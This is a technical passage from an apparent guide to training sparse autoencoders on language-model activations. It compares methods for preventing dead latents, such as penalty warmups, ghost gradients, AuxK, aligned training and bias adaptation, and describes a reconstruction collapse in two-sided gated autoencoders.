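The effect can be large in Anthropic's April 2024 setup, which scales activations to an average length of √n, where n is their dimension, and uses a default λ of 5. If a latent's encoder and decoder start with the same random direction and the autoencoder does not yet reconstruct anything, the dot product r · dᵢ of the reconstruction error r and the latent's direction dᵢ has a typical size of 1.

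According to the gradient in the opening section, an input makes the latent fire more strongly only when 2r · dᵢ exceeds λ. If the matches are normally distributed, this happens on about 1% of the inputs that activate the latent. At λ = 0.5, a tenth of the way through the warmup, it happens on about 80%.

Anthropic increased the penalty to its full value over the first 5% of training in this setup. In its January 2025 setup, this warmup lasts the entire run, as it does in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

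*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses 10,000 steps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains autoencoders on medical text, uses 5,000.

A short warmup of the sparsity penalty λ protects the original latents but not those resampled later. If the penalty reaches full strength at step 10,000 and the first resampling comes at step 25,000, the new latents face the full penalty immediately. A warmup over the whole run would start them at a lower penalty, but L0 and the reconstruction error would keep changing with λ until the end, and stopping early would leave a less sparse dictionary than planned.

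The evidence for these warmups is mostly that successful setups include them. Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that it had not tested every choice, and in January 2025 that it had not tested its choices extensively. Lieberum and colleagues report their warmup settings without a comparison run.

### Starting with a larger k

For a TopK autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty, the equivalent of warming up λ is to start with a large k and lower it gradually, so that more latents fire and receive gradients early in training.

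According to the formula from the section on checking activations, with 8,192 latents and an outlier severity of 5, raising the starting k from 64 to 1,024 should lower the share of latents that start dead from about 94% to about 62%. Even a large k cannot help the 20% whose pre-activations are never positive. The other latents have to learn something useful before k falls, or they will fall outside the top k again.

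Developers of sparsify, a training library from the research group EleutherAI, report success fixing dead latents by decaying k linearly, but they give no figures.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a similar schedule to the number of nonzero entries in a matrix inside the model, rather than to the number of latents active on an input. It lowers this number over the first half of training and fixes the positions of the nonzero entries for the last 20%. The paper reports that fixing the positions stabilizes convergence, which suggests that a TopK run should also spend some time at its final k.

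### Lowering the learning rate at the end

Adam keeps taking sizable steps even when the autoencoder is close to a good solution. If the gradients are pure zero-mean noise, a typical step with β₁ = 0.9 is still about 0.23 times the learning rate. The weights therefore keep moving around the solution until the learning rate falls.

Both of Anthropic's setups lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a 20% decay phase. However, Sam Stevens notes in a guide to training sparse autoencoders that OpenAI did not use learning-rate decay.

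| | Learning rate | Sparsity penalty | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Warmup over 1,000 steps | Warmup over 10,000 steps | 0 |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Decay over the last 20% | Warmup over the first 5% | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Decay over the last 20% | Warmup over the whole run | 0.9 |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | Warmup over 1,000 steps | Warmup over 5,000 steps | 0 |
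| *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* | Warmup over 1%, decay over 20% | None on the latents (TopK) | 0.9 |

Learning-rate decay conflicts with late resampling, because resampled latents need to move a long way. Mendoza-Smith resamples every 1,000 steps while the learning rate follows a single cosine curve over 5,000 steps. If that curve ends at zero, a latent resampled at step 4,000 starts with about 10% of the peak rate. The last 1,000 steps account for only 1.3% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, so the latent has little chance to move far from the weights it was given at resampling.

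### Time to train after the last resampling

The training time left for new latents is best measured in tokens, because rare latents learn from only the few tokens they fire on. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 gets 1,000 examples from 100 million tokens, or about 24,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096. Bricken and colleagues leave 90% of the run after their last resampling, and Bangachev and colleagues leave at least 20%, but the same percentage provides far fewer examples in a short run than in a long one.

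Resampling temporarily raises L0, so two runs with different sparsity coefficients are hard to compare if only one has just resampled.

Some later setups do not use resampling. Anthropic's April 2024 setup left few latents dead, and resampling did not improve the loss. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used resampling only for gated autoencoders trained with the original loss. About 40% of the latents in those autoencoders were still dead at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, while JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had few dead latents without resampling.

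### Whether to set β₁ to zero

Setting β₁ to zero removes Adam's average over past gradients, so each step follows the current batch. This may help latents that fire rarely, because their weights then change only when they receive a gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, when a latent fires once after a long inactive period, Adam keeps updating its weights for many steps without new gradients to correct them.

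A single gradient still moves a weight by about 32α in total with either setting, but the movement is spread over many steps with β₁ = 0.9 and happens in one step with β₁ = 0. This is why the first step for β₁ = 0 is so large in the table of step sizes, and why the restart matters more when resampling with that setting.

In February 2024, Anthropic recommended β₁ = 0 as one of several training improvements. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from the interventions it listed, and it added a note to the February advice that its view of β₁ had changed. Its two later setups use β₁ = 0.9.

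Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024) tested the February advice at three sites in a small two-layer language model. Setting β₁ to zero typically improved loss recovered at a given L0 and was never worse than the default, which the update gives as 0.99. Adam's usual default is 0.9, so if 0.99 is not a typo, the test compares zero with a much longer gradient average than most people use.

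In the initial tuning experiments for *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that values of β₁ below 0.9 gave JumpReLU autoencoders slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues also use β₁ = 0. *Resurrecting the Salmon* takes the setting from *Jumping Ahead*, so its use there is not independent evidence.

Stevens sees no clear consensus on Adam's β values. Either setting is reasonable without resampling, but if the run uses resampling, the calculation above supports using 0.9, or at least restarting the learning rate.

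### Muon and Signum

The sparsify developers also report that replacing Adam with Muon or Signum fixed dead latents and cut training time by about half. They wrote this in a comment in an online discussion and gave no dead fractions or comparison runs. When they later stacked several TopK layers and trained them with Muon, the number of dead latents still grew with the number of layers. A somewhat lower learning rate reduced the dead fraction to about 3%.

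Signum averages past gradients and moves each parameter by the learning rate α, opposite to the sign of the average. Muon averages a weight matrix's past gradients, then adjusts the result so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. Neither divides by a running average of squared gradients, so both avoid Adam's problem with newly resampled latents.

Muon cannot revive a dead latent directly. If the latent's row in the averaged gradient is zero, its row in the update is zero too. Under Signum, a latent that has just died can keep moving for hundreds of steps, because its averaged gradient shrinks but keeps its sign. That movement might revive the latent or push it further from firing.

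The published evidence for Muon mostly concerns speed. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it converged roughly 2 to 10 times as fast as Adam on activations from a small Qwen model. The paper tested few variations and describes its setup as probably not optimal. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports a speedup of up to 5 times. Both papers study autoencoders with a different mathematical form from those described here, so the speedups may not carry over.

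The optimizer that reduces loss fastest early in training does not always reach the lowest final loss. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) trained a two-layer network to recognize handwritten digits. Muon reduced the loss fastest at first, but after about 400 iterations its loss kept oscillating while Adam's continued to fall. Switching from Muon to Adam at iteration 40 gave a lower training loss than using Adam throughout.

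A fair comparison of optimizers also needs several random seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained one Adam-based method three times on synthetic data, with 4,096 latents. Two runs ended with no dead latents and scored about 0.70 on recovery of the true features. The third ended with 291 dead latents and scored 0.58. Someone comparing single runs of each optimizer could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the optimizer.

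## Auxiliary losses and other ways to keep latents alive

An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the training loss that gives dead latents a gradient. It changes their weights gradually, whereas resampling replaces them all at once. Other methods are meant to prevent latents from dying, by constraining their weights or controlling how often they fire.

### Ghost gradients

Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. For each input, the method works as follows:

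1. Run the autoencoder normally and compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Run the dead latents alone, with an exponential in place of ReLU. Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and this scaled output.
5. Rescale that error so that it equals the ordinary reconstruction error.
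6. Add the result to the total loss.

If g is the output of the dead latents before scaling, the added term is

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{z_i} d_i, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s\,g \rVert^2, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2 \lVert g \rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r - s\,g \rVert^2}.$$

The code has to treat s and c as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise c would cancel the squared error, the term would reduce to ‖r‖², and the dead latents would get no gradient from it.

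The exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets a gradient, which it would not get with ReLU.

*A note on ghost grads* warns that several implementations mistakenly add the decoder bias b_d to the output of the dead latents. These latents are trained to predict the residual, which no longer contains b_d because the ordinary reconstruction already includes it. Adding b_d again forces the dead latents to cancel it before they can explain any of the residual.

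The case of a single dead latent shows what the loss does. If its decoder direction has length one and makes an angle θ with the residual, the gradient on its pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z} = -\,c\,\lVert r \rVert^2 \left(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Training raises the pre-activation only when this gradient is negative, which requires an angle of less than 60 degrees. At wider angles, the loss lowers the pre-activation while turning the decoder direction toward the residual, so it helps the latent fire only after the direction has turned far enough.

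Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. Autoencoders trained this way performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic argued that this could be worthwhile because more than half of the latents in very large autoencoders could be dead even with resampling.

Suppose that compute grows in proportion to dictionary size and that a method revives every dead latent but multiplies compute by q. For the same compute, a smaller dictionary trained with the method then has more live latents than a larger one trained without it if more than 1 − 1/q of the larger dictionary's latents are dead. For ghost gradients, at double the compute, this threshold is 50%.

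Google DeepMind measured a smaller overhead. Each gradient step took 50% longer, but total training time rose by about half as much or less because loading the data also takes time. The 50% step overhead lowers the break-even point to 33%.

### The bug that improved training

In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its implementation of the ghost loss. The code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss applied to the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, counting the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty but not the ghost term.

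Anthropic also became more cautious about the method. Ghost gradients were a big improvement in one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team wrote that it did not understand well when or why ghost gradients help.

Google DeepMind's replication suggests why the bug helped. The ghost loss scales the dead latents' combined output to half the residual's length, however many latents are dead. The total gradient on their pre-activations therefore depends on the direction of that output but not on the number of dead latents, so each dead latent gets less when more are dead. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents, each dead latent gets about 50 times as much gradient when 1,000 are dead as when 50,000 are. Marking all latents as dead spreads the gradient over the whole dictionary.

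To correct this, the researchers multiplied the ghost loss by the dead fraction. They then varied the number of initial steps on which every latent counted as dead, from 0 to 100,000. Raising this number steadily improved results with the original loss but made little difference with the rescaled loss, which fits the explanation.

A dead latent's own weights get gradients only from the ghost loss, and Adam largely cancels any constant factor in those gradients. Rescaling the ghost loss may therefore act partly through the shared bias b_d, or through latents that count as dead but still fire occasionally.

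At a given L0, the original ghost loss recovered more loss than training with no intervention but typically less than resampling. The rescaled version was about as good as resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100. These results held from a one-layer model up to Pythia-2.8B. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations, while ghost gradients did relatively better on MLP outputs. This surprised the researchers because the outputs are only a linear transformation of the activations plus a constant. Dropping the factor c barely changed performance, and switching ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm.

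Some runs diverged, which the researchers traced to latents that the code had marked as dead but that occasionally fired strongly. The exponential then amplified these strong activations. The researchers capped the exponential at one for positive pre-activations and did not see the problem again. Google DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to replace resampling as its default.

Anthropic also soon moved away from ghost gradients. Its January and February notes now carry notices that its views on them have changed and refer readers to the March 2024 update, where it found that several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful gains.

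In April, Anthropic described a setup that uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training and ghost gradients did not improve the loss. Anthropic considers the change to the L1 penalty its most important since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The penalty now multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, which is left unconstrained. The older setup often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries, but the new one worked with several million latents.

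### How AuxK works

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues developed for TopK autoencoders, keeps the idea of training dead latents on the residual but removes most of the scaling steps. On each input, it takes the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the error of the main autoencoder:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in A} f_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 .$$

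The set A contains the selected dead latents. Gao and colleagues usually set the weight α to 1/32 and k_aux to 512. More generally, they set k_aux to a power of two close to half the activation's dimension. They normalize the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of the residual changes during training. In the rare cases where the loss is undefined, they set it to zero.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. At the paper's batch size of 131,072 tokens, that takes only about 76 steps, so a latent that stops firing soon becomes eligible for the auxiliary loss.

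AuxK adds about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already calculated. By the earlier break-even calculation, AuxK is worth using when more than about 9% of latents would otherwise be dead.

Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to α or k_aux. The result for α is expected with Adam. A dead latent's own weights get gradients only from the auxiliary loss, so halving α halves all of those gradients but leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged.

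AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but it does not directly train them to enter the top k. Suppose k = 1, the input is (3, 2), and two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both their encoder and decoder. The first latent has the larger pre-activation, 3, so it is selected. This leaves a residual of (0, 2), which the second latent reconstructs perfectly with its pre-activation of 2. If the second latent is dead, its auxiliary loss and gradient are both zero, yet it does not fire. It revives only when its pre-activation exceeds the first latent's on some input.

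### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Gao and colleagues combine AuxK with an initialization that gives each latent a random decoder direction and sets the encoder matrix to the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to scale. The two matrices can then change independently during training. Anthropic's April 2024 setup uses the same initialization.

The gradients in the opening section suggest why this helps. Early in training, the autoencoder reconstructs little, so the residual is close to x − b_d. With a zero encoder bias, a latent fires only on inputs that align with its encoder weights. If its decoder points in the same direction, its output reduces the error on every such input, as long as the output isn't too large. If the decoder direction is unrelated, the output points away from the residual about as often as toward it. The reconstruction loss then does little to keep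 the latent firing, and in a standard autoencoder the L1 penalty pushes its activations toward zero.

The main evidence for AuxK and the transposed initialization is an ablation on GPT-2 small, using autoencoders with about 2 million latents and k = 32. The 90% dead fraction quoted in the opening section comes from the same ablation. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to using both together.

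The 7% figure comes from a different run, in which they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, so the difference between 90% and 7% does not isolate the effect of the two techniques. About 1.1 million latents were still dead in that run. The researchers stopped it before it converged because they had limited compute, and more training might have revived some of those latents.

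Their comparison runs also show that methods other than AuxK can keep the dead fraction low. The ReLU and gated autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small used resampling, while those trained on GPT-4 mostly used a warmup of the L1 penalty instead. These runs had about as few dead latents as the TopK runs, or fewer.

In a later replication, Anthropic also used the transposed initialization for TopK and gated autoencoders. Both reconstructed inputs clearly better than the standard design at the same L0, although Anthropic had tuned them less and had not added an auxiliary loss like ghost gradients.

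### Where AuxK falls short

AuxK cannot revive most dead latents when outlier severity is high, as explained in the section on checking activations. It is also less effective when the autoencoder has to be very sparse.

*SynthSAEBench* tests this on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, an average of 34 of them active at once. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents and train on 200 million samples, with five random seeds for each L0 from 15 to 45. Even with the AuxK auxiliary loss, dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders (see the section on resampling).

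The two-latent example suggests one reason. At an L0 of 15, the autoencoder has to leave out many of the features in the input. A dead latent can learn one of these omitted features well enough to make its auxiliary loss small but still activate too weakly to be selected. *SynthSAEBench* does not test this explanation.

Matryoshka autoencoders have an additional problem with ordinary AuxK, which trains every dead latent on the residual left by the full dictionary. In this benchmark, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, as do the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. A dead latent among the first 128 is therefore needed to reduce a much larger residual, the one left by those 128 alone.

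The benchmark's modified loss trains the dead latents in each block on the residual of the matching prefix:

$$L_{\text{aux},m} = \min\!\left(\frac{N_m}{k_{\text{aux}}},\, 1\right) \lVert (x - \hat{x}_m) - \hat{e}_m \rVert^2 .$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, N_m is the number of dead latents that this prefix adds to the previous one, and ê_m is the output of the latents selected from those N_m. The factor in front weakens the loss when few latents are dead. With k_aux set to 384, half the input dimension, the factor cannot exceed one third for the first block, which has only 128 latents.

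This change reduced the number of dead latents and improved the Matryoshka autoencoders, most clearly at low L0, but some latents still died. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the autoencoders' drop in quality at low L0 to these dead latents rather than to the architecture.

On the same data, standard L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the penalty warmed up gradually. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time by how well each matches the remaining residual, never had any dead latents. They also reconstructed the input best but recovered the true features poorly.

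A latent in a real model can also be alive without representing anything researchers want to find. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, a forecasting model from DeepMind. One of the 4,096 latents in an autoencoder with k = 32 detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. But some latents followed GraphCast's grid of the globe rather than the weather. These latents also fire, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the cyclone detector by counting dead latents.

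### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* changes how the autoencoder defines its encoder weights. It starts from the alignment score, the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction. In ordinary autoencoders the scores form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0, and the paper argues that the latents near 0 are artifacts of training. Bricken and colleagues used the same dot product to help identify their ultralow density cluster.

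A score of 1 has a simple meaning. If all biases are zero and the input is the latent's own decoder direction, the latent fires with strength 1 and reproduces the input exactly. Aligned training forces every latent to have this score. Each latent has a freely trainable vector aᵢ, from which the method calculates the encoder weights:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i .$$

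For example, let dᵢ = (2, 0) and aᵢ = (0.1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.2, so the fraction is (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2. The encoder weights are (0.1, 0.5) + 0.2 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0.5), and their dot product with dᵢ is 1. Training can still change the decoder direction, the biases, and the part of the encoder weights perpendicular to the decoder direction.

The calculation takes one dot product per latent per step, which is negligible compared with the compute needed to encode thousands of inputs. It adds no loss term or hyperparameter.

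The experiments used 50 million tokens and activations from layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Dictionaries ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. With 4,096 latents, about 20% were dead in the standard ReLU autoencoders and almost none in the aligned ones. Dead latents also fell to near zero in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on Gemma.

At matched L0, aligned ReLU autoencoders also had better reconstruction on both models at all three sizes, and the advantage held in a longer test with 500 million tokens. Aligned TopK dictionaries from different random seeds resembled each other more closely than standard ones did.

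The results were less uniform on a test of whether removing a few latents can erase an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, from a classifier. Aligned training did better at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma, standard training did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110 and worse above that.

The constraint in aligned training does not guarantee that latents stay alive, although the paper describes the method as eliminating dead latents structurally. A latent with encoder weights and decoder direction (1, 0) has a score of 1. If its encoder bias is −5 and b_d is zero, it is inactive on every input with norm below 5 and gets no gradient from those inputs. The near-zero fractions of dead latents are therefore an experimental result for two language models and may not carry over to activations with a large constant offset.

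How much a method improves results also depends on the baseline. A standard autoencoder with 20% of its latents dead is easier to improve on than Anthropic's April 2024 setup, where dead latents were already rare.

The alignment score is also the same for useful and useless latents once aligned training fixes it at 1. Even in ordinary autoencoders, its correlation with automated interpretability ratings was 0.32, so it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in those ratings.

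### Setting how often latents fire

A latent's bias offers more direct control over whether it fires. Anthropic's January 2025 setup initializes each latent's encoder bias to meet a target firing rate (see the section on checking activations), so about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, regardless of dictionary size. Far more latents therefore receive gradients early in training than will be active at the end.

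Anthropic noted that in its April 2024 setup, larger dictionaries could easily start with a worse reconstruction. The newer setup initializes the encoder to the decoder's transpose multiplied by n/m, where n is the activation's dimension and m is the number of latents. This keeps the starting output from growing with the dictionary.

The initialization only helps at the start, so the setup also has a loss for latents that fall silent later. Anthropic calls it the pre-act loss:

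$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6},$$

where θᵢ is the latent's threshold. On every input where the latent's pre-activation falls short of the threshold, the loss pushes the two closer together. Unlike AuxK, it reaches latents with negative pre-activations, but it takes no account of whether the latent would improve the reconstruction.

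Anthropic's published formula uses the activation fᵢ instead of the pre-activation zᵢ used above. As written, it would give the encoder almost no gradient, because fᵢ is zero whenever the latent is silent. The name of the loss suggests that Anthropic meant zᵢ, and anyone implementing it should check that the encoder weights of silent latents receive a gradient.

The weight λ_P is tiny because the loss acts on so many inputs. Between two firings, the pushes on a latent's pre-activation add up to about 0.3 times the length of its decoder direction if it fires on one input in 100,000, and 30 times that length if it fires on one in 10 million. The loss is therefore strongest, relative to a latent's other gradients, for the latents closest to dying. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but did not report the fraction of latents that were dead with and without it.

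Group Bias Adaptation adjusts the biases throughout training. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divide the latents into groups and give each group its own target firing rate. The method lowers the bias of latents that fire too often and raises the bias of those that almost never fire, so a dead latent can revive without any gradient. Using different targets allows the latents to represent both common and rare features.

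The paper proves that bias adaptation recovers all the underlying features when the data come from the paper's own statistical model, in which activations are sparse mixtures of those features. The proof covers a simpler version of the algorithm, without the grouping used in practice. It does not show that the grouped method finds the true features of a language model, where nobody knows whether the assumptions hold. The evidence on language models is experimental and covers models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

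### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it adds | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients | A loss that trains all dead latents on the residual through an exponential | About double the compute (Anthropic), or 50% more per gradient step (Google DeepMind) | Large gains on one-layer models and little difference on larger ones at Anthropic; about equal to resampling after Google DeepMind's correction |
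| AuxK | A loss that trains the top dead latents on the residual | About 10% | Ablation on GPT-2 small; weak at high outlier severity and at low L0 |
| Transposed initialization | Encoder weights that start parallel to the decoder directions | None during training | Same ablation; also part of Anthropic's setup with under 1% dead |
| AuxK by prefix | A separate residual for each block of a Matryoshka autoencoder | Not reported | Fewer dead latents on synthetic data, but not zero |
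| Aligned training | Encoder weights whose dot product with the decoder direction is always 1 | Negligible | Near-zero dead fractions on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B |
| Encoder-bias initialization | Starting biases that give every latent the same firing rate | One pass over a sample | Anthropic's judgment, with no separate test |
| Pre-act loss | A small push toward firing on every input where a latent is silent | Not reported | Anthropic's judgment, with no published figures |
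| Group Bias Adaptation | Biases that follow target firing rates during training | Tracking each latent's firing rate | Proof for a simpler version on idealized data; experiments on models up to 1.5 billion parameters |

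## Collapse when activation thresholds begin to learn

A run can reconstruct well for tens of thousands of steps and then fail within a few steps of a scheduled change, as happened in the best-documented reconstruction collapse. Wieciech and colleagues at Amazon Web Services studied this collapse in the training histories of about 200 runs. They found a setting that appears to prevent it, but their explanation of why it works is less certain.

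### A latent that fires with either sign

An ordinary latent is either zero or positive, so a dictionary needs two latents for a quantity such as pressure that can be too high or too low. The two-sided gated autoencoder lets one latent cover both cases. (In practice the two sides are rarely opposites in meaning. In a blinded audit, two language models acting as judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 of 135 latents.)

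Each latent first measures how well the centered input matches its own decoder direction, then turns the match into a gate value:

$$t_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_d), \qquad \pi_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i .$$

The scale αᵢ is positive, and training adjusts both αᵢ and βᵢ. The latent fires positively when πᵢ is above a threshold δᵢ⁺, negatively when πᵢ is below −δᵢ⁻, and not at all in the dead zone between them. A separate scale and offset turn tᵢ into the activation strength.

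The thresholds affect whether a latent fires but not how strongly. In a ReLU autoencoder, one bias controls both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who designed the one-sided gate, suspect that a ReLU latent's threshold therefore has to be set where true and false firings are mixed, since a higher threshold would distort the latent's strong activations.

Allowing negative activations makes the dead zone essential for sparsity, because a two-sided latent is silent only when its gate value falls inside that zone. A very negative bias silences a one-sided latent, but it makes a two-sided latent fire negatively on almost every input.

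### Where the threshold's gradient comes from

Moving a threshold changes the main reconstruction only when the threshold crosses an input's gate value, and then the reconstruction jumps. The main reconstruction error therefore gives the thresholds no gradient. They learn from the sparsity penalty and from the auxiliary reconstruction that gated autoencoders use, in which the distance between the gate value and the threshold serves as the latent's strength. If e is the error of that auxiliary reconstruction and λ_aux its weight in the loss, the gradient on the positive threshold is

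$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i^+} = (2\lambda_{\text{aux}}\, e \cdot d_i - \lambda)\; \mathbf{1}[\pi_i > \delta_i^+] .$$

Whenever a latent fires positively, the penalty pushes its threshold up. The auxiliary term pushes the threshold down if the error still points along the latent's direction. Without the auxiliary term, thresholds can only rise. When Wieciech and colleagues removed this term at an MLP output of Pythia-1B, 98% of latents were dead and L0 stayed near 2 at every penalty strength.

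The indicator makes the gradient zero when the latent is inactive, so a dead latent keeps whatever thresholds it had when it died. Ordinary resampling gives it new weights but leaves those thresholds unchanged. A threshold reset during resampling returns them to their initial value.

The auxiliary reconstruction can also badly understate the effect of moving a threshold. Suppose a latent has αᵢ = 1, βᵢ = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, and its activation strength equals tᵢ. On an input with tᵢ = 0.505, it contributes 0.505 to the main reconstruction but only 0.005 to the auxiliary one. If the threshold rises to 0.506, the latent stops activating, so the main reconstruction loses 0.505 while the auxiliary one loses only 0.005. If the main reconstruction was perfect before, its squared error rises by 0.255.

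### How JumpReLU thresholds learn

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of a JumpReLU threshold from inputs close to it (see the opening section). With a rectangular window of width ε around the threshold θ, each input inside the window contributes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{2\theta_i\, r \cdot d_i - \lambda}{\varepsilon},$$

where r is the error of the main reconstruction.

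Suppose that θ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.1, and that the error along the latent's direction is 0.3 when the latent is silent. An input just below the threshold then contributes (0.3 − 0.1)/0.1 = 2 to the threshold's gradient. Just above the threshold, the latent fires with strength 0.5 and overshoots, leaving an error of −0.2 and a contribution of −3. If both kinds of input are equally common, the average gradient is −0.5, so training raises the threshold. This is the correct direction, because firing would lower the squared error by only 0.05 (from 0.09 to 0.04) and add 0.1 to the penalty.

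*Resurrecting the Salmon* describes this estimate as a local average over the batch and notes that triangular or Gaussian windows smooth it similarly. The estimate accounts for the whole jump in the main reconstruction, unlike the gradient in the two-sided design.

JumpReLU training can look broken when it is only slow, perhaps partly because few inputs fall inside a narrow window. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post based on one practitioner's experience, reports that with the original method, L0 hardly drops during the first billion tokens and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to have no effect during that period. With Anthropic's later method, L0 responds to the coefficient after fewer tokens.

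### Freezing the thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues kept all thresholds at their initial value for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps on SmolLM3-3B, and for the first 40,000 of 225,000 on Pythia-1B. They do not explain why. As with a penalty warmup, the likely purpose is to keep the penalty from silencing latents before they learn a useful direction.

At 128 activations per step, the threshold freeze on SmolLM3-3B lasts for about 10 million activations, nearly two passes through the training data. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has 65,536 thresholds, and they all start to train at once at step 80,001.

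### The collapse in SmolLM3-3B

The collapse occurred in the residual stream after layer 18 of the 36-layer model. The table shows the final R² of the 24 full-width runs, which had 32,768 latents and an initial threshold of 0.5.

| Sparsity coefficient | L0 | R², seed 0 | R², seed 1 | R², seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 751–761 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 272–276 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
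| 3.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 109–113 | 0.795 | −0.081 | 0.840 |
| 6.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 68–75 | −0.520 | 0.833 | −0.189 |
| 9.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 48–50 | 0.937 | −0.460 | −0.721 |
| 1.53 × 10⁻³ | 33–41 | −1.20 | 0.454 | 0.807 |
| 2.44 × 10⁻³ | 27–28 | −0.436 | −4.26 | 0.447 |
| 3.89 × 10⁻³ | 27–32 | 0.359 | 0.814 | −2.20 |

At the two weakest penalty settings, all three seeds reconstruct almost perfectly. At the other six, the best run reaches only 0.937, and results do not worsen steadily as the penalty increases. The coefficient that produced that run gives −0.721 with another seed, at nearly the same L0. With only one seed, one of these settings could easily have looked safe.

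The sparsity was achievable, since half-width runs with 16,384 latents at the same site never fell below an R² of 0.985. The full-width design also worked at the other five sites (the MLP and attention outputs of both models and the residual stream of Pythia-1B). At an L0 of 64, it had the best R² of the compared methods at three of these sites and was within 0.016 of the best at the other two.

Wieciech and colleagues describe the failing site as the one with the highest dynamic range, but they do not publish a measurement of that range. Overall variance cannot explain the failure, because their error and R² figures imply that it was more than 20 times higher in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, where training stayed stable.

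### What the other runs rule out

They first suspected the long freeze and the width of the dictionary. To test the freeze, they trained 12 new full-width runs for 450,000 steps, all with seed 0, an initial threshold of 0.5 and no threshold resets. They used freezes of 0, 40,000 and 80,000 steps with an auxiliary weight of 1, and an 80,000-step freeze with an auxiliary weight of 0.3, each at three sparsity settings. All 12 runs collapsed.

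Changing the length of the freeze or reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.3 therefore does not prevent the collapse. The auxiliary weight may still affect how severe it is. With an 80,000-step freeze, the lowest R² was −12.0 at a weight of 1 and 0.44 at a weight of 0.3, but three runs per weight are weak evidence given the variation between seeds in the table above.

They tested the width using earlier pilot runs at the same site. The table combines these with the reported runs and excludes the 12 new runs. Onset is the median time from when the thresholds are released to a sustained tripling of the error, under the classification rule in the section on measurement.

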